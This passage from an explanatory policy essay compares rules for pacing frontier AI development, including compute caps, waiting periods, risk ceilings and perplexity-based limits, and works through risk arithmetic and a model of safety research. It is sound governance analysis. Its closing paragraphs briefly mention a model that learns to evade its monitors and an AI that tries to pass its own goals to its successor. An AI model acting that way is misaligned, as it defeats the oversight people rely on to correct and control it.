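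Minimum shares also stay the same when tests get faster. Officials would adjust them after measuring how quickly capabilities were growing. They could also decide to loosen them in response to better oversight, but this wouldn't happen automatically. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job they run and sort the jobs with a mixture of AI and human classification, and that an independent auditor verify the result. Better auditing might even slow companies down, because the limit becomes stricter as the auditor gets better at spotting disguised capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share of computing power for capabilities at 15% from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year.

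The nine-month rule doesn't loosen either, and it slows development more when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the best one. Companies would also tend to release a model publicly before using it in their own research, giving outsiders time to find its problems.

Under a legal risk ceiling, a company at the cap may speed up deployment as soon as assessors lower their risk estimates, without any new decision. The ceiling therefore converts verified safety gains into speed, as in Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, but with the government setting the target level of risk.

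The AI Futures Project nevertheless called the ceiling its best guess at the ideal rule. A company under a ceiling gains from anything that reduces risk, such as choosing a safer but less efficient design or withdrawing a model that misbehaves. A cap on computing power does not reward these choices. But the group warned that companies would press assessors to call their AI safe, and that a government could use disputed estimates to punish a company it disliked.

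In November, Westover (2026), another writer at the organisation, argued against tying pace to safety cases for now in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Because the pressure to continue is strong, he expects companies would carry on as before with a stamp of approval. He also thinks this kind of rule would slow them too late, when the danger is already near. As a stopgap, he prefers cruder limits, such as a six-month version of the rule about older models. The August proposal had already said that a ceiling would need more preparation than the other options, so the two positions mostly differ in emphasis.

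Amodei's November outline combines a fixed wait with a rule that responds to safety. He proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The passage that Lifland quotes would let an agency increase the wait substantially but doesn't mention shortening it.

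Suppose the wait is 75 days and AI cuts an evaluator's work on each model from 60 days to 10. The company still waits 75 days, so the evaluator's spare time grows from 15 days to 65. A fixed wait therefore keeps the whole gain as a safety margin, at least until somebody changes the law. The wait need not delay ordinary customers, since it restricts only the use of the model to build stronger ones.

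The wait would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving models in many small steps. Even if it applied to every improvement, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which Lifland expects would cause a delay of about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of commercial pressure.

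Amodei's fifth principle is closer to a ceiling, since the government would block training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. A company that could show the improvement could continue, so better oversight could let it move faster even with the waiting period in place.

| Rule | What happens when oversight improves |
|---|---|
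| Pause | Nothing at first, but officials may end it sooner |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Nothing, unless officials change the shares |
| Only older models for AI research | Nothing, unless officials change the age |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Nothing, unless officials change the length |
| Capability thresholds | Companies may pass a threshold sooner |
| Risk ceiling | Companies at the cap may go faster as soon as assessors lower their estimates |

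### When a full offset does no harm

Under a ceiling on monthly risk, a company can use the whole gain from better oversight to move faster and still reduce total risk. Suppose a milestone is 24 months away and the risk of catastrophe is 1% a month. The total risk of getting there is 1 − 0.99^24, or 21%. If better oversight lets the company reach the milestone in 12 months at the same 1% a month, the total risk falls to 11%. The faster pace offsets 100% of the reduction in monthly risk, but total risk still falls because the exposure lasts half as long.

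The company would have faced the same total risk at its old pace. If all the risk comes from advances, and better oversight halves the risk of each one, the old pace carries a risk of 0.5% a month for 24 months, which is also 11% in total. The next table compares four speeds after this improvement.

| New pace | Risk per month | Months to milestone | Total risk by the milestone | Total risk after 24 months if development continues | Offset per month |
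|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5% | 24 | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| 1.5 times | 0.75% | 16 | 11% | 17% | 50% |
| 2 times | 1% | 12 | 11% | 21% | 100% |
| 3 times | 1.5% | 8 | 11% | 30% | 200% |

If the danger ends at the milestone, all four speeds are equally safe and the fastest brings the benefits soonest. If development continues in the same way, going faster raises the risk by any given date. A company that doubles its pace then faces the same 21% risk over two years as before the improvement, although it advances twice as far.

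State hazard can make speed even safer. Suppose that half of the original 1% is state hazard and half is step hazard, and that better oversight halves both. At the old pace, each is now 0.25% a month. If the company triples its pace, step hazard rises to 0.75% and the total returns to 1%. The company then reaches the milestone in eight months with a total risk of 8%, compared with 11% if it had kept the old pace. This assumes that state hazard doesn't grow with capability, but it probably does.

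The argument can fail in several ways, most obviously if the monthly estimate is wrong. If the new oversight tools don't work and the company doubles its pace anyway, the true risk is 2% a month, which brings the total over 12 months back to 21%. If the faster pace also leaves less time to examine each model, so that each advance becomes twice as dangerous, the true risk is 4% a month and the total is 39%. Speed is harmless in the table only because every advance gets equally good scrutiny at every pace.

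The second failure is that the danger continues after the milestone. Companies have always gone on to build stronger models, and reaching the milestone wouldn't by itself give them a reason to stop. A government that relies on this argument should therefore say in advance what will make the world safer at that point, such as an international agreement ready to take effect or a proven method for controlling stronger systems.

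Total risk also depends on the number of companies. The AI Futures Project's example allows each of three companies a 1% risk a month. If all three used their full allowance for 24 months, the total risk would be about 52%. The group expected a total closer to 40%, down from 75% at full speed, and described its threshold as enormously high by the standards of aviation.

Finally, the table leaves out what people could learn with more time. A company that takes 24 months instead of 12 gets another year of safety research, which might make the later advances much safer. The choice between speed and delay then depends largely on how productive the research is.

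### What a year of safety work could buy

Gan studies this in a companion to the race model in which labs gave back about a quarter of a safety gain. He leaves the race out and asks what a regulator could promise if a lab obeyed the rules. The lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the risk of every later model by the same proportion, so that

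monthly risk = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the risk.

Most of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project scenario used in the race model, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. At that speed, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually all mental work in 18 months. Gan adds that computing power doubles every six months and the lab normally spends half of it on capability research and 5% on safety.

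The regulator promises that monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling of about 5% for the whole industry, or 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake. With no safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, this takes at least 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The two promises leave 30 months for it. If research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

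In the policy that Gan examines most closely, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research for the first 12 months and doesn't advance its AI. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the other seven eighths for safety research and finishes a year later than it would have at full speed. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. If research is as productive as he assumes, the chance is 2%.

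Under this rule, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The loss looks small mainly because, in the model, AI services become much more valuable after the 30 months. A regulator who could be sure that research is at least as productive as Gan assumes could use a version with a much smaller loss. The lab would spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then give customers 39% of its computing power while it advanced. Customers would lose 4.1% over five years, but the chance of catastrophe would be 8% even if research were exactly as productive as he assumes.

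These results support using saved time for safety before using it for speed, but the percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, so Gan set its value in the model such that a year's early pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40%, the AI Futures Project's figure for a regime of safety cases. He notes that other estimates of the danger are far below 75%, including medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The model also assumes that companies obey, that assessors can measure risk, and that the danger ends when development does. A company seems very unlikely to give up all its customers for 30 months, given that Anthropic has so far accepted a 14-day restriction on one use of its models.

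The answer depends heavily on whether early safety research still protects later models. In the basic scenario, the safety-first policy needs research productivity to be 1.21 times the minimum that any rule requires. If half of the safety knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the policy needs 2.2 times that minimum.

Gan also calculates when delay is most valuable. He adds up the monthly risks still to come. At the start of the full-speed path they total 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of ordinary safety research removes about 0.119 from this total, while waiting for that month adds only 0.002. The benefit of an extra month shrinks as capability grows. From about month 16, waiting adds more risk than the research removes, because the current model is already dangerous and most of the path is complete.

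The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view. It most wants to slow down late, when haste is more dangerous and smarter AI can do more of the safety research. Bostrom also allows in his 2026 paper that a later pause could be worth more. Gan tests the idea in a model where safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the path and half of the early knowledge fades. The best time to start a year's pause then moves from the beginning to month nine, but waiting until then improves the result by only three percentage points. In his model, people who are unsure when research will be most productive lose little by starting early. Westover's point about braking distance also supports an early start.

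In the same model, a cap on computing power causes the same delay however productive safety research is, so less productive research leads only to higher risk. A ceiling limits the monthly risk and lets the delay grow instead. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling delays development by 12 months if research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that believed it had only a year's lead would face great pressure to raise the ceiling long before a delay of 25 or 52 months ended. The speed-up that a ceiling allows when oversight goes well, which can offset the whole safety gain, is therefore more likely to happen than the slowdown it requires when oversight goes badly.

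### Speed limits that adapt

A speed limit caps how much capability or deployment may grow in a given period. Even if oversight improves, companies can't speed up until the regulator raises the cap. An adaptive speed limit lets the regulator change the cap as evidence arrives. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing itself as adaptive, going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience and slowing down when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions.

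The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) give a theoretical reason to prefer such limits. People can learn about a technology's dangers by doing, as when a stronger model reveals an unexpected fault, or by waiting, as when researchers study an existing model or a slow harm becomes visible. A strict limit prevents some learning by doing, while a loose one leaves little time for learning by waiting, and a regulator may not know which kind will teach more. Gan writes that Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit is best for a regulator who judges each rule by its worst result across the possible ways of learning.

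This result is useful to a regulator who can't predict what AI-assisted oversight will reveal. But the rule with the best worst-case outcome may not have the best average outcome, and another rule could do better if the regulator knew how people would learn. The result also doesn't show how far a particular improvement in testing should raise the limit, or guarantee that officials will lower the limit after bad news.

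A speed limit also needs a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed one based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One example of a milestone, from the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

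Pachocki's rule would permit faster AI as oversight improves, but only in steps. If a company doubled the speed of its existing monitoring without developing a successor to it, it would not meet his example milestone. It could not cross the limit and would keep the gain as a safety margin. Much therefore depends on the choice of milestone, because a company could meet "reviews take half as long" through speed alone but would need better detection to meet "evaluators find 90% of the hidden faults that outsiders plant."

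Perplexity has problems as a measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes Pachocki's proposal but points out that perplexity doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company might therefore make a model much more capable without approaching the limit. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help, though less than other pacing rules. They expect companies to find ways around a perplexity limit, but think a safety case would be even easier to game because it doesn't rest on a concrete number.

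### Ways to keep part of the gain

A monthly ceiling on risk only loosely limits total risk. In Gan's scenario, the industry could obey the ceiling for all 30 months and still face up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, although the policies he simulates lead to much lower risk. He suggests limiting the total directly with a budget for cumulative risk. If the budget for the next two years were 11%, a company that doubled its pace while keeping risk at 1% a month would use up the budget in the first year and then have to stop. A budget addresses the problem of development continuing past the milestone, but it relies on the same uncertain risk estimates as a ceiling.

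A government could also lower the cap whenever oversight improves. In the table above, if the risk of each advance halved and the cap fell from 1% to 0.75% a month, companies could go 1.5 times as fast while preserving half of the monthly gain. This rule follows from the arithmetic, but none of the proposals discussed here includes it. It would give companies less reason to pay for better safety, because they would lose half of the reward. Half is only an example. The case for giving more of the gain to speed gets stronger as people become more confident that the gain is real and that the danger will end at the milestone.

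The slowest part of oversight should limit the pace. This is an inference from Amdahl's law and the reviewer-day example. If the agency in that example wants to keep a fifth of its time free for surprises, it can handle only 1.7 times as many models as before, instead of 2.2 times. Hearings, the time it takes to withdraw a model and the time a slow harm takes to appear may set still lower limits. However, companies would have a strong reason to attack whichever stage was slowest, and might get a hearing that protected people cut. An opponent of AI could also abuse the rule by keeping an agency short of staff. The agency should therefore publish how long each stage takes and what it is for, so that others can tell useful delays from those caused by neglect.

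New oversight tools could also go through a trial before they justify any extra speed. Amodei's waiting period applies to new models, so extending it to tools is another inference. For published safety research, the AI Futures Project similarly suggests starting with 5% of computing power, adjusting the rules until they work, and only then raising the share to 25%.

In the 24-month example, suppose a new tool seems to halve the risk of each advance, and the agency uses it alongside its old checks for six months before letting companies double their pace. If the tool works, the milestone arrives after 15 months, rather than 12 without the trial, and the total risk is 11% either way. But suppose the tool doesn't work, and relying on it at double speed would raise the true risk to 4% a month. Without a trial, the agency might discover the mistake after six months and return to the old pace,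 for a total risk of 31%, compared with 21% with a trial. A three-month delay seems worth accepting to avoid that extra risk, provided that six months is long enough to expose a bad tool.

The pace should also fall automatically if oversight gets worse. Several proposals do part of this. Assessors under a ceiling can raise their estimates, Amodei's agency can lengthen the wait, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend its six-week delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. But all of these require somebody to announce bad news while companies are waiting to move ahead. A stricter rule would fix the triggers in advance. For example, the permitted pace might drop by a third if reviewers missed more than a fifth of planted errors or the backlog passed a set length, and stay there until the agency had met its standard for six months. These numbers are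 only illustrations, and an agency would have to choose its own from experience.

The trigger for slowing deployment should rely on tests that outsiders run, because anyone who has to slow down after reporting a problem has a reason to hide it. If an independent group plants errors to test the oversight and publishes the results, failures to catch them are harder to hide.

Slowing development reduces step hazard but not the risk from models already in use. If oversight gets worse because a model has learned to evade its monitors, the agency needs to restrict or withdraw that model as well as slow the next one. In its argument for a risk ceiling, the AI Futures Project considers a company that catches its AI trying to pass on its own goals to the next model. The group writes that slowing down would probably help, but that the company should really stop using that AI until it has a good remedy.
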